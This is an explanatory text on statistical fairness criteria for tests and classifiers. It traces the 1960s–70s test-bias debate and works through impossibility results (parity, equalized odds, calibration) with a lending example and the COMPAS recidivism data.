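Most of these definitions are decades older than their current names. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 put American employment and admission tests under scrutiny, and *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate that followed among test designers and researchers.

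In 1966 Anne Cleary called a test biased if a single line for predicting performance from scores was consistently too high or too low for some group. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could be unbiased by this definition while a group with lower average scores got a much smaller share of the places than its share of the capable people. Thorndike wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number in that group who could succeed, so that (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) is the same in every group.

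Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection* focused more directly on the applicant. Under Cole's "equal opportunity model", people who could succeed have the same probability of selection whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues published the same formula under almost the same name more than forty years later. Cole also made their argument about incentives, that an institution with a poor predictor for one group should suffer the consequences. Under selection by predicted performance, the group suffers them instead, because a weak test pulls its members' predictions towards their group's average, so few of them clear a high cutoff.

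Cole worked through cases with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places. In one, a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but minority applicants have lower averages on the test and on later performance. About 31% of them could succeed, against 50% of the majority. Choosing the best predicted performers selects 4.5% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority. Thorndike's rule selects 13.3% of the minority and 21.6% of the majority. Cole's rule selects 16.4% of the minority and gives capable applicants in either group a 0.32 chance of selection. The institution gives up some successful recruits. In the two cases with the largest loss, the expected success rate of those selected fell from 0.88 to 0.81 and from 0.81 to 0.75.

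By 1976 researchers had written down every criterion above that applies to a decision. Applied to the same loans, with a threshold of 0.5, they disagree about whether anything is wrong:

| Proposal | What must be equal | Name today | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1971 | Number selected ÷ number who could succeed | None | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Einhorn and Bass, 1971 | Chance of success at the cutoff | None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
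| Cole, 1973 | TPR | Equal opportunity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linn, 1973 | PPV | Predictive parity | 0.857 | 0.632 |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | TPR and FPR | Equalized odds | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | PPV and FOR | Sufficiency | 0.857 and 0.273 | 0.632 and 0.097 |

Some of these authors, including Linn, describe criteria without recommending them. Thorndike's ratio supports the opposite of the complaint about selection rates, because Group B gets more loans than it has repayers and Group A gets fewer than it has.

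Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that the conflict was mathematical. Write r with two subscripts for the correlation between two variables, so that r(A,S) is the correlation between group and test score. Darlington restated the criteria as rival values for it:

- Cleary's criterion: r(A,S) = r(A,Y) / r(S,Y)
- Thorndike's criterion: r(A,S) = r(A,Y)
- No link between group and score once the outcome is known: r(A,S) = r(A,Y) × r(S,Y)
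- No link between group and score at all: r(A,S) = 0

If group and outcome correlate at 0.2 and the test correlates with the outcome at 0.5, the four criteria give 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the "fair" correlation between group and test score. Thorndike's 0.2 falls between Cleary's 0.4 and the third criterion's 0.1, and Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or group and outcome do not correlate. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2016 theorem has the same two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Cleary's criterion matches sufficiency and the third matches separation, but only when the variables are jointly normal.

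*The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) explained four rival models in nontechnical language. Work on new definitions mostly stopped after a special journal issue in March 1976. Nobody had found a statistical reason to prefer one criterion, and several participants had concluded that there wasn't one, because each criterion expressed a different view of what applicants and institutions owe each other. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank job-seekers by percentile within their own ethnic group, which gives every group the same distribution of scores and so amounts to statistical parity. Congress banned the method in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

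### Errors in the recorded outcome

Thorndike complained that the debate assumed the measure of success was perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased. Every criterion in this family still depends on that assumption, because its formula either conditions on Y or gives the probability of Y.

Suppose the bank's records wrongly mark one in four of Group B's repayers as defaulters, whether or not they got a loan. The decisions are the same, but the auditor now counts 180 good loans and 200 bad ones in Group B instead of 240 and 140. The true positive rate stays at 0.8, since the error removes the same fraction of approved and refused repayers. The measured false positive rate becomes 200 / 775 = 0.26, so a classifier that meets equalized odds appears to fail it. The measured positive predictive value drops from 0.632 to 0.474.

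Calibration is worse affected, because an audit can miss the error. A model trained on these records will learn that people in Group B repay three quarters as often as they really do, so someone with a true 0.8 chance of repaying gets a score of 0.6. An auditor who uses the same records will find the score perfectly calibrated. With the threshold at 6/7, even an applicant in Group B who was certain to repay would score 0.75 and be refused.

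The record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *The Fairness Field Guide* recounts a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a tool that American health systems apply to about 200 million people a year. The tool used predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for how sick a patient was. Black patients faced more barriers to care and so cost less at the same level of illness. They made up 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised that to 46.5%. A score can be calibrated to costs in both groups and still understate how sick one group is.

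Test researchers had the same problem with college grades and supervisors' ratings. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* argues that any method that relies on an outside measure of success has to assume the measure is unbiased, and that a biased one can make a fair test look unfair. Many researchers turned instead to checking single questions for differential item functioning, which Janice Scheuneman introduced in 1979. This method checks whether people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, regardless of group, which is separation with ability in place of Y. In practice the best available measure of ability is usually the score on the whole test, so the comparison will not reveal a disadvantage that is equal across all questions. The profession has since taken a broader view of fairness, and *Educational Measurement Fifth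 Edition Chapter 14* (2026) treats it as a concern from the design of a test to the use of its scores.

Even when the recorded outcomes are correct, these criteria can fail to distinguish situations that most people would judge differently. Hardt and colleagues describe two such situations. In one, ethnic groups repay at different rates, so the score combines an applicant's financial record with a stand-in for ethnicity, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, repayment depends only on income, which differs between the groups, and the score is income. They construct numerical versions of the two in which group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution. Both scores satisfy sufficiency and fail equalized odds by the same amount, though only the first looks like ethnic profiling.

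## Why does statistical parity conflict with other criteria?

The bank in the lending example approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. That satisfies equalized odds, yet the bank approves 56% of Group A and only 38% of Group B. To close this gap and keep its error rates equal across groups, it would have to approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Some weaker criteria can hold alongside parity.

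### Splitting the gap in selection rates

Write p_A and p_B for the two base rates, here 0.6 and 0.3. Each group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). Now imagine that the bank handled Group A's applicants with the error rates it has for Group B. It would approve a share TPR_B × p_A + FPR_B × (1 − p_A) of them. Group A's actual selection rate can differ from this imagined one only because of error rates, since the applicants are the same. The imagined rate can differ from Group B's selection rate only because of base rates, since the error rates are the same. Adding the two differences gives the whole gap between Group A's selection rate and Group B's:

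gap = p_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B)

In the lending example the error rates match, so the base rates account for everything: (0.6 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18.

The factor TPR − FPR is the difference between a repayer's and a defaulter's probability of getting a loan. Matsui Smola and Smola call it the predictive signal and derive the same identity for the whole distribution of a score. The signal is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect classifier. When error rates are equal across groups, the parity gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by the signal, so a better classifier has a larger parity gap. If the bank improved its TPR to 0.95 and its FPR to 0.05 in both groups, the parity gap would widen from 0.18 to 0.27.

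When the groups' error rates differ, the split of the gap between base rates and error rates depends on which group is the reference. Suppose the bank cut its FPR in Group B to 0.1 and changed nothing else. Group B's selection rate would drop to 0.31 and the gap would grow to 0.25. The formula above attributes 0.21 of that gap to base rates and 0.04 to error rates. Swapping the groups' roles gives an equally valid formula, which attributes 0.18 to base rates and 0.07 to error rates. An auditor who reports how much of a gap is due to base rates therefore has to name the reference group.

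### Parity and equalized odds

Equalized odds makes both differences in error rates zero, and parity makes the whole gap zero. What remains is

(p_A − p_B)(TPR − FPR) = 0

Either the base rates are equal, or TPR = FPR. In the second case, the bank approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so its decisions carry no information about who will repay. The argument depends only on these rates, so it applies however the bank reaches its decisions, even if it uses a separate model or threshold for each group.

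Bargh and colleagues show the same result graphically. On a plot of TPR against FPR, the combinations that give a group a fixed selection rate q form a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p, which is −0.67 for Group A and −2.33 for Group B. Because the slopes differ, the two groups' lines cross only once, where TPR and FPR both equal q. So if the bank wants to approve 56% of each group with equal error rates, it must approve 56% of the repayers and 56% of the defaulters in each, the same rates it would expect from choosing applicants at random.

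Matsui Smola and Smola also show that a classifier satisfying both statistical parity and equalized odds makes at least as many mistakes as one that always predicts the more common outcome. Of the 2,000 applicants, 1,100 would default, so refusing everyone would result in 900 mistakes. The bank's current classifier makes 400. If all mistakes count equally, no classifier that satisfies both criteria is better than refusing everyone.

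The same conflict applies to scores. When base rates differ, a score that has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, must be independent of the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the weaker criteria, which compare only average scores, conflict too. If repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters, the overall averages still differ because one group has a larger share of repayers. They match only if repayers and defaulters have the same average score.

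### Parity and sufficiency

Every repayer is either an approved applicant or a refused one, so a group's base rate is a weighted average of its PPV and its FOR:

base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR

A group's base rate equals its selection rate times its positive predictive value (PPV), plus its rejection rate times its false omission rate (FOR). For Group A this is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60, and for Group B it is 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.30. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and sufficiency requires equal PPVs and equal FORs. If both criteria hold, every term in the formula is the same for the two groups, so their base rates must be equal.

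In this example, a useless classifier cannot satisfy both parity and sufficiency. If the bank approves everyone, it satisfies parity, but 60% of its loans to Group A are repaid and 30% of its loans to Group B, so it fails sufficiency. A perfect classifier satisfies sufficiency but fails parity, because it approves 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B.

When base rates differ, calibration rules out even the weak form of parity, which requires only equal average scores. If a fraction s of the people with score s in each group repay, each group's average score equals its base rate. In the lending example, the calibrated scores average 0.6 in Group A and 0.3 in Group B.

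*Legally grounded fairness objectives* (Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison, 2020) gives a proof that also covers more than two groups or outcomes. Parity means that knowing a person's group does not help predict the decision. Sufficiency means that the group does not help predict the outcome once the decision is known. If both hold, the group does not help predict the outcome at all, so base rates are equal across groups.

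Their experiment shows the trade-off in practice. They trained a classifier on data about defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, and chose a separate threshold for each racial group to balance three criteria. The gap in selection rates shrank from 0.236 to 0.029 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.162 to 0.033, but the gap in PPV grew from 0.062 to 0.154. Parity and equal false positive rates improved together because the classifier started far from both, and parity and equalized odds conflict only when a classifier is close to satisfying both.

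When only parity holds, subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows where the base-rate gap goes. With q for the common selection rate,

p_A − p_B = q(PPV_A − PPV_B) + (1 − q)(FOR_A − FOR_B)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the PPV gap and the FOR gap. It must equal 0.3 in the lending example, so at least one of those gaps must be 0.3 or more. The bank can influence whether the difference appears among the people it approves or the people it refuses.

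### Pairs that can hold together

The proof requires equal PPVs and equal FORs at once. With only one of them, a good model can satisfy parity even when base rates differ. Summaries often overstate this result. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, write that parity can hold together with either equal PPVs or equal negative predictive values (1 − FOR) only if base rates are equal or the model is useless.

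Suppose a bank with a better score than the one above approves 200 people in each group, of whom 180 repay. Both selection rates are 0.20 and both PPVs are 0.90, so statistical parity and predictive parity hold, but the groups' FORs differ. Of the 800 applicants refused in each group, 420 in Group A would have repaid, an FOR of 0.525, compared with 120 in Group B, an FOR of 0.15.

Repayers in Group A have good reason to object, because each has a 30% chance of a loan, against 60% in Group B. The bank approves 180 repayers in each group, but Group A has twice as many. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) state in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* that the ratio of the true positive rates has to be the inverse of the ratio of the base rates. The bank therefore cannot also satisfy equal opportunity, as a third criterion, unless it approves no repayers.

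Satisfying both statistical parity and equal PPV also requires more lending errors as lending grows. At 560 approvals per group, Group B's PPV cannot exceed 0.536. To match that in Group A, the bank would have to lend to 260 people who would default and refuse 300 who would repay.

Some of the overstatement comes from inconsistent definitions of "predictive parity". *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term for what others call sufficiency, which does conflict with statistical parity. The review by del Barrio and colleagues states the conflict in this broad sense, then shows that statistical parity and predictive parity are compatible for yes-or-no decisions, where predictive parity means only equal positive predictive values (PPVs).

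Parity can also hold with equal opportunity. Suppose the bank's decisions in Group A stay the same, and in Group B it approves the same 240 repayers but 320 defaulters instead of 140. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.8 and a selection rate of 0.56, but the FPR is 0.20 in Group A and 320 / 700 = 0.457 in Group B.

This is possible in theory, but it would be an odd choice for a bank because it would add 180 bad loans in Group B and no good ones. The natural way to approve more of Group B is to lower its threshold. With the four-valued score behind the example, the bank would approve everyone in Group B who scores 0.6 or more and 180 of the 200 who score 0.3. That would include 294 of the group's 300 repayers, a TPR of 0.98, and equal opportunity would fail in Group B's favour. If the bank may only approve people in order of their scores, statistical parity and equal opportunity hold together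 only when it approves nobody or at least 96% of each group.

Parity is also compatible with equal false positive rates if the bank rejects more of Group A's repayers. If it keeps its decisions for Group B and approves only 300 of Group A's 600 repayers along with the same 80 defaulters, it approves 380 people in each group. The FPR stays at 0.2 in both groups, but the TPR is 0.5 in Group A and 0.8 in Group B.

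*Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that, without statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity are compatible if false positive rates may differ. To satisfy both in the lending example, the bank would have to cut its bad loans in Group B from 140 to 40. Both groups would then have a PPV of 0.857 and a TPR of 0.8, but the FPR would be 0.20 in Group A and 0.057 in Group B.

### The cost in accuracy

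When two groups have different base rates, statistical parity forces a classifier to make some errors, even if no other fairness criterion is imposed. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

A group's error rate is (FP + FN) / n, where FP and FN are its numbers of false positives and false negatives and n is its size. Its selection rate minus its base rate is (FP − FN) / n, because the true positives cancel. A sum of two counts is never smaller than their difference, so the error rate is at least the distance between the selection rate and the base rate. Under parity both groups have the same selection rate q. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the distances from q to the two base rates add up to at least 0.3, so the two error rates do too.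 If each group has 1,000 applicants, the classifier makes at least 300 mistakes in total, and at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. More data or a better algorithm cannot lower these minimums.

In Zhao and Gordon's extreme case, everyone in one group has a positive outcome and everyone in the other has a negative one, so under parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 1. A classifier that approves everyone satisfies parity and reaches this minimum, because it is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second.

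For an ordinary classifier, though, the floor is a poor guide to how many errors parity would add, because it is a minimum for the total error, not for the increase. The bank's error rate is already 0.2 in each group, and the sum of 0.4 is above the floor. Using the same score, the bank could reach parity with the fewest mistakes by approving 480 people in each group. It would refuse the 80 people in Group A who score 0.6 and approve 100 of the 200 in Group B who score 0.3, which would raise its mistakes from 400 to 456. A nearly perfect classifier would add far more mistakes, since it starts with almost none and has to end with at least 300.

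Zhao and Gordon's bound also weights both groups equally, whatever their size. Suppose Group B had only 100 applicants and the bank approved 60% of each group. It could be right about everyone in Group A and wrong about 30 people in Group B, with an overall error rate under 3%. A lender that looked only at the overall rate might conclude that parity had barely reduced accuracy, although 30% of its decisions in Group B were wrong.

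All of these errors are measured against the recorded outcome, so people who choose parity because they distrust the records will not accept the lower bound on error as a measure of parity's drawbacks.

### Which pairs conflict

When base rates are equal, no pair of criteria conflicts, because a classifier with equal error rates then also has equal selection rates, PPVs and FORs. The table covers unequal base rates. The conditions for combining equalized odds with predictive parity and with sufficiency come from Matsui Smola and Smola. In rows with an example, the first figure is for Group A.

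| Pair | Can both hold when base rates differ? | Condition or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | Only with a useless classifier | TPR = FPR |
| Statistical parity and sufficiency, or calibration within groups | Never | None |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | Yes | TPRs and FORs differ, for example TPR 0.30 and 0.60 |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | Yes | FPRs differ, for example 0.20 and 0.457 |
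| Statistical parity and equal false positive rates | Yes | TPRs differ, for example 0.50 and 0.80 |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Yes | FPRs differ, for example 0.20 and 0.057 |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only in special cases | No false positives, or no true positives |
| Equalized odds and sufficiency | Only in special cases | The classifier is always right, or always wrong |

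## Why can a calibrated score not have equal error rates?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Within a year, several researchers had shown why both claims could fit the same data. When base rates differ and an imperfect score means the same thing in every group, people with the same outcome must receive different average scores depending on their group, for at least one outcome.

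### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide which defendants to release before trial. A defendant answers a questionnaire, and the software returns a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica got two years of scores through a public records request and searched court records for new arrests within two years of each score. It treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, so a positive prediction is unfavorable to the defendant.

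| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 or more, reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Scored 5 or more, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Scored below 5, reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Scored below 5, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| False negative rate | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.63 | 0.59 |

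ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to score 5 or more. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. Northpointe emphasised the positive predictive values, which are close for the two groups. In its reply, ProPublica described Northpointe's view that the test is informative and unbiased, and so serves its customers, mainly judges, well. ProPublica argued that the test looks very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

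Chouldechova analysed these 6,150 defendants and found that the choice of cutoff does not explain the disagreement. COMPAS is roughly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. When scores of 5 or above are labelled "high risk", its positive predictive values are nearly equal for both groups, but its error rates differ at every cutoff. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

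Neither side noticed a flaw in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years but kept those who had already reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the whole dataset. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 0.55 and 0.49. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. The correction therefore weakens Northpointe's case a little and leaves ProPublica's main finding unchanged.

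A more serious problem is that arrest records miss many crimes, so the true gap in base rates between groups may be larger or smaller than the recorded gap. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

### Chouldechova's identity

Northpointe's researchers had already remarked that equal error rates are hard to achieve when base rates differ a lot. Chouldechova found the equation behind this. Take a group of n people with base rate p:

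- The group has p × n positives, and the classifier finds a share TPR of them, so TP = TPR × p × n.
- Among people predicted positive, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- The group has (1 − p) × n negatives, and the false positive rate is FP divided by that number.

Putting the three together gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

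The first factor, p / (1 − p), is the odds of a positive outcome. In the lending example, the odds of repayment are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in Group A and 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 in Group B. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the odds can differ, so the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds.

Suppose the bank improved its classifier until the PPV and the TPR were both 0.8 in both groups. It would approve 480 repayers and 120 defaulters in Group A, and 240 repayers and 60 defaulters in Group B, so one in five loans in each group would default. But Group A has 400 defaulters and Group B has 700, so the false positive rates would be 120/400 = 0.30 and 60/700 = 0.086. A defaulter in Group A would be 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as one in Group B. This factor of 3.5 is also the ratio of the two groups' odds of repayment, 1.5 / 0.43.

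In the COMPAS data, the odds of reoffending are 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.06 for Black defendants and 966 / 1,488 = 0.65 for white defendants. A score with equal PPVs and TPRs for both groups would therefore give Black defendants a false positive rate 1.63 times that of white defendants. With Barenstein's correction, the factor is about 1.73.

In ProPublica's data, the actual ratio of Black to white false positive rates is 1.91, which the identity splits into three factors. The odds of reoffending contribute a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flags a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones (0.72 against 0.52), which contributes a factor of 1.38. Its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants contributes a factor of 0.85, which narrows the gap. So predictive parity forces some imbalance in the error rates, but not this particular one.

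A developer can equalize both the false positive rates and the PPVs, but the false negative rates will then be unequal. Chouldechova calculated the effect of lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, with the PPV for both groups at the white value of 0.59. The false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 0.28 to about 0.7, so the score would miss most Black reoffenders. To avoid this, the developer would have to accept unequal false positive rates or unequal PPVs.

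The gap in false positive rates can lead directly to unequal punishment. In Chouldechova's simplest model, a high-risk label moves a defendant from the minimum penalty to the maximum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the label added ten months, the COMPAS gap of 0.21 would make the average penalty about two months longer for Black defendants who will not reoffend than for white defendants who will not reoffend.

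### An exception: no false positives

If a classifier makes no false positives, then PPV = 1 and FPR = 0, whatever the base rate. Suppose the bank approves 300 of the 600 repayers in Group A, 150 of the 300 in Group B, and no defaulters in either group. The PPV is 1, the TPR is 0.5 and the FPR is 0 in both groups, so predictive parity and equalized odds both hold even though the base rates differ.

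Statements of the result often leave out this exception. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, the three rates can all match only if base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. The bank in this example is far from perfect, since it refuses 450 people who would have repaid. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, avoids the problem by assuming that the predictor makes both kinds of error.

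The exception is hard to use in practice because the bank would need applicants in each group who are certain to repay. In the lending example, even applicants with the highest of the four scores repay only 90% of the time, so any threshold that approves anyone also approves some defaulters. The exception also does not equalize repayment rates among the applicants the bank refuses. In Group A, 300 of the 700 refused applicants would have repaid (43%), compared with 150 of 850 in Group B (18%), so sufficiency fails.

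### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Instead of equal error rates, they used two balance conditions, which require the groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome and the same average score among people without it. If a score meets both conditions and is calibrated within groups, either the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

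The proof starts by adding up scores. Calibration says that a fraction s of the people with score s are positives, so the scores of those people add up to the number of positives among them. In Group A, 480 applicants score 0.9, which makes 432 points, and 432 of them would repay. Doing this for every score value gives

Group A: 480 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.3 + 40 × 0 = 600

Group B: 40 × 0.9 + 340 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.3 + 420 × 0 = 300

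Calibration makes each group's scores add up to its number of repayers. The score therefore determines only how that total is divided between repayers and defaulters.

Now let x be the average score of a group's defaulters and y the average score of its repayers. Dividing the group's total by its size gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or

y = 1 − x × (1 − p) / p

For each base rate this is a straight line, y = 1 − 0.67x for Group A and y = 1 − 2.33x for Group B. The example's averages lie on these lines, at (0.366, 0.756) for Group A and (0.182, 0.576) for Group B.

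The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and meet only at x = 0, y = 1. At that point every defaulter scores 0, because scores cannot be negative, and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same, and both groups can share any point on it. Giving everyone the shared base rate as a score would then satisfy all three conditions, but it would not distinguish between applicants.

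The lines separate because giving defaulters the same average score lowers repayers' average score more in Group B. Suppose defaulters average 0.1 in both groups. In Group A, 400 defaulters take 40 of the 600 points and leave 560 for 600 repayers, an average of 0.93. In Group B, 700 defaulters take 70 of the 300 points and leave 230 for 300 repayers, an average of 0.77. Any points that an imperfect score gives to defaulters must come from repayers, and Group B has more defaulters receiving points and fewer repayers losing them.

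The equation for the line can be rearranged as x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y), which again contains the odds, p / (1 − p). If repayers had the same average score in both groups, the average score of defaulters in Group A would be 3.5 times that in Group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues place almost no restrictions on how the scores are made. The procedure can sort people in any way, assign some of them at random and use information that reveals their group, so the theorem applies to a judge's estimates as well as to software. It also covers yes-or-no decisions if everyone approved is given their group's PPV as a score and everyone refused is given their group's false omission rate. The theorem holds for the bank that never lends to a defaulter, too. The bank refuses every defaulter, and its refused applicants would score 0.43 in Group A and 0.18 in Group B, so balance for the negative class fails.

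COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so they can satisfy sufficiency but not calibration. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the theorem still constrains them if they also satisfy equalized odds at every threshold. Replacing each score with the reoffending rate among people who received it gives a calibrated score. Because the new score depends only on the old one, it still has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. The theorem therefore applies to the new score, so every original score must correspond to a reoffending rate of exactly 0 or 1.

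### Equal error rates at one threshold

The lending example is consistent with these results. The theorem applies to a single score that has to be both calibrated and balanced, and the bank's score is calibrated within groups but fails both balance conditions. The bank's decisions at a threshold of 0.5 have equal error rates, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, but they fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

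A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives a similar example. Two groups of 50 people have 40 and 10 positives, and the classifier flags every positive and 20% of the negatives in each group. If each flagged person's score is their group's PPV (40/42 or 10/18) and everyone else's is 0, the score is calibrated, but flagged people in the two groups have very different scores.

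A single threshold gives equal error rates only if it puts both groups at the same point on their ROC curves. There is no particular reason for this to happen, since a model usually predicts better for one group than for the other. In the lending example, it happens at a threshold of 0.5. If the bank lowered the threshold to 0.3, it would approve every repayer in both groups, but also 90% of Group A's defaulters and 40% of Group B's.

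### Keeping calibration and one error constraint

A developer who insists on calibration might settle for balance in only one class. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) study this option in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They call the average score of the negatives the generalized false positive rate, and one minus the average score of the positives the generalized false negative rate. These are the ordinary error rates when the score is always 0 or 1.

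Every calibrated score for a group lies on a straight line on a plot of the two error rates. This is the line from the proof above with y replaced by 1 − y. One end is the perfect score, which makes no errors, and the other is the score that gives everyone the group's base rate. The two error rates therefore rise and fall together. To match one error rate between two groups, the developer moves one group's score along its line until that rate is the same for both.

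If the developer cannot improve the score for the group with the higher error rate, the only way to equalize the error rates is to make the score worse for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information about a random share α of the people in the better-predicted group and giving each of them the group's base rate as a score. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has, on average, the same base rate as the whole group. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method can equalize the error rates with fewer errors.

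Suppose the bank wants repayers to have the same average score in both groups. They now average 0.756 in Group A and 0.576 in Group B, so the bank has to lower Group A's average. But even if it withheld information on everyone in Group A and gave them all 0.6, the repayers' average there would still be above 0.576, so the bank cannot meet the constraint with this score.

Suppose instead that better data on Group B raised its repayers' average to 0.70. The bank could then match the averages by withholding information on a share

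α = (0.756 − 0.70) / (0.756 − 0.60) = 0.36

of the applicants in Group A. At the threshold of 6/7, where only a score of 0.9 earns a loan, about 172 of the 480 top-scoring applicants in Group A would lose their loans by lot. Nobody in Group B would gain anything. The gap between the groups' defaulters would also grow, because their average in Group A would rise from 0.366 to 0.45, while in Group B it would stay at 0.13.

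Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. When predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, they equalized the generalized false negative rate between women and men, but the gap in false positive rates widened. When predicting heart disease, they equalized a weighted sum of the two error rates between middle-aged people and seniors, counting a missed case three times as much as a false alarm. The groups were already almost equal on this measure, so equalizing it did little harm to the predictions.

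On COMPAS, calibrated scores could not have equal generalized false positive rates for Black and white defendants. This rate is the average score of people who did not reoffend, and for Black defendants it was higher than the white base rate. Even giving every white defendant the white base rate as a score would not have raised the white rate enough. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it is often better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to partly satisfy both, and that improving predictions for the group with more errors would help most. They also prove that calibration and two different error constraints can hold together only if prediction is perfect.

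### Weakening calibration

One could also look for a compromise by keeping both balance conditions and relaxing calibration. The philosopher Benjamin Eva has defended a condition called base-rate tracking, which requires the average score minus the base rate, E(S) − p, to be the same in every group. Calibrated scores meet this condition because they average exactly p, but a score can also meet it without being calibrated. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups of three people, whose base rates are 2/3 and 1/3. A score of 5/6 for everyone in the first group and 1/2 for everyone in the second exceeds the base rate by 1/6 in both groups.

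They prove that base-rate tracking still conflicts with equalized odds, by which they mean the two balance conditions. If defaulters average x and repayers average y in both groups, a group's average score is x + p(y − x), so the difference between the groups' averages is

(p_A − p_B)(y − x)

Base-rate tracking requires this difference to equal p_A − p_B. If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1, and for scores between 0 and 1 that means y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Statistical parity requires the difference to be zero, so y = x. An imperfect but informative score with balanced classes therefore always has a gap in average scores that is too large for parity and too small for base-rate tracking. The bank's decisions, treated as scores of 0 and 1, have a gap of 0.18, while parity requires 0 and base-rate tracking requires 0.30.

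When COMPAS scores are reduced to two categories, the share of defendants labelled higher-risk also differs from the share who reoffended, and in opposite directions for Black and white defendants. Miconi points out that COMPAS put 58.8% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, although 51.4% reoffended, and 34.8% of white defendants, although 39.3% reoffended.

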